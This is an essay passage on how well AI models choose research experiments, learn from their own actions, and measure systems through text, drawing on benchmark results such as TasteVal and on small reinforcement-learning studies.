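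### Choosing experiments as well as experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments in AI research, such as those on how to train a language model. In each of eight tasks, the model described an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent ran it and reported the results. The model then chose the next experiment, up to a limit of 40 hours of computing on one chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the paper compares each model with the best expert on each task. If the expert needed 20 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 10, the model counted as twice as efficient.

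Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.4. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A model that ignored its results would be unlikely to do this well, so the failures in older models don't show a permanent limit.

The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. But Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake random variation for improvement. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature. The tasks also had clear scores, and when the researchers withheld the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of two older models roughly halved, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance.

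Thinking more between experiments may help as much as using a better model. Claude Opus 5.0 was 1.38 times as efficient when the software made it keep reasoning while experiments ran, although the range (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain. In these runs it often wrote down a prediction before it saw the result, which makes surprises harder to overlook.

Models do less well when they judge research plans on paper. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, while the researchers agreed with each other on an estimated 77%. This measures agreement with researchers' preferences, not whether the research would succeed, so it doesn't show that models need results to judge well.

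### Models that learn from their own actions

"Text-trained model" described GPT-3 well, but it describes fewer of today's leading models, which also learn by reinforcement. If a model writes a program that passes its tests, training makes similar steps more likely. The score depends on what the program did, not on a written account of it. Many models also learn from images, and they run programs and search the web while they work. Some of Ríos-García and colleagues' agents operated a real atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a fine tip across it.

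Learning from one's own actions could be better than learning from the same feedback second-hand. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, tested this with eight pairs of copies of a small Qwen3 model. Each copy gave two answers in a row, each A or B. In each pair, one copy received a reward 90% of the time after answering B and then A, and 10% of the time otherwise. The other received the same rewards as the first, whatever it answered. Both then learned a new task. The copy whose answers affected its rewards improved more in all eight pairs, by about 4 percentage points on average.

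But unlike Ben, who receives Ana's results with a correct record of what she did, the second copy received rewards attached to answers that hadn't earned them. In Schulz's next experiment, both copies trained on identical answers that Schulz had fixed in advance and received the same number of rewards, but the rewards depended on the answers for only one of them. That copy again learned the new task faster, although neither had chosen its answers. An accurate link between action and result was enough to help, and it could have come from a record of somebody else's actions.

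### Can a model measure something through text?

The pendulum example had five situations, and models have now been in all of them.

| Situation | A model in the same position |
|---|---|
| Being told the law | One that had only a summary of a hidden player's behaviour (Rahmani and colleagues) |
| Being told the law and its reason | One that had the player's program, which shows how it chooses each move (Rahmani and colleagues) |
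| Receiving reported data | One that received another run's queries and answers (Geng and colleagues) |
| Watching passively | A chatbot with a camera pointed at the pen (Science News) |
| Setting the lengths oneself | One that sent its own queries to a hidden program (Geng and colleagues) |

A model that types an input into a hidden program and gets the output back has both intervened on the program and measured it. The reading arrives as text, but it depends on the program, as the readings in Glasgow depended on the crystal. In the table of pendulum cases, accounts came as text and measurements came through contact, but that division doesn't hold for a system whose inputs and outputs are all text. The adults in the blicket study were in a similar position, since they clicked on objects on a web page and never touched a box.

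A pendulum is different. A model could send a length to a simulation and get a period back, but it would have measured the simulation, as Ben did with his program that used the small-swing formula. It could ask Ana to time a metre-long pendulum released from 60 degrees. It would then have chosen the intervention, but it would have to trust the data she reported. Or it could control a motor that sets the length and read a light sensor that times the swing. That would be as much a measurement as what Lima and Arun did with their laser, even if the model only handled strings of digits.

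The models in *TasteVal* were between these cases. They chose every experiment, but a coding agent ran it and wrote the report. They could also read the measurements that the software logged while an experiment ran, which, unlike the report, did not depend on the coding agent's interpretation.

### Understanding or use of evidence?

The gains from testing mostly show that models use evidence better when they collect it for a purpose. GPT-4o did worse when given the same data from another run, and the Bayesian program didn't reliably learn more from GPT-4o's queries than from random examples. The querying model also had a guess, a test of that guess, and its own written analysis of the result. A transcript can include all of these, so the gains are not evidence of an understanding that only direct contact with the system could give.

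Most of these experiments also measured whether a model had found the right rule, which is only a first step toward understanding why the rule holds. Jaffe and Sherburn came closer to testing understanding when they asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments without running them. The models saw a description of each experiment and the earlier results from the same run, many of which came from experiments by other models or people. By reading alone, the best models have closed about half the gap between the error from assuming that the last score will repeat and the smallest error that chance variation allows.

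For the list programs, Geng and colleagues gave half the marks for stating the right procedure and half for stating it simply. A model could therefore have earned full marks without sending a query if it had read the sentence "the program returns the third number in the list".
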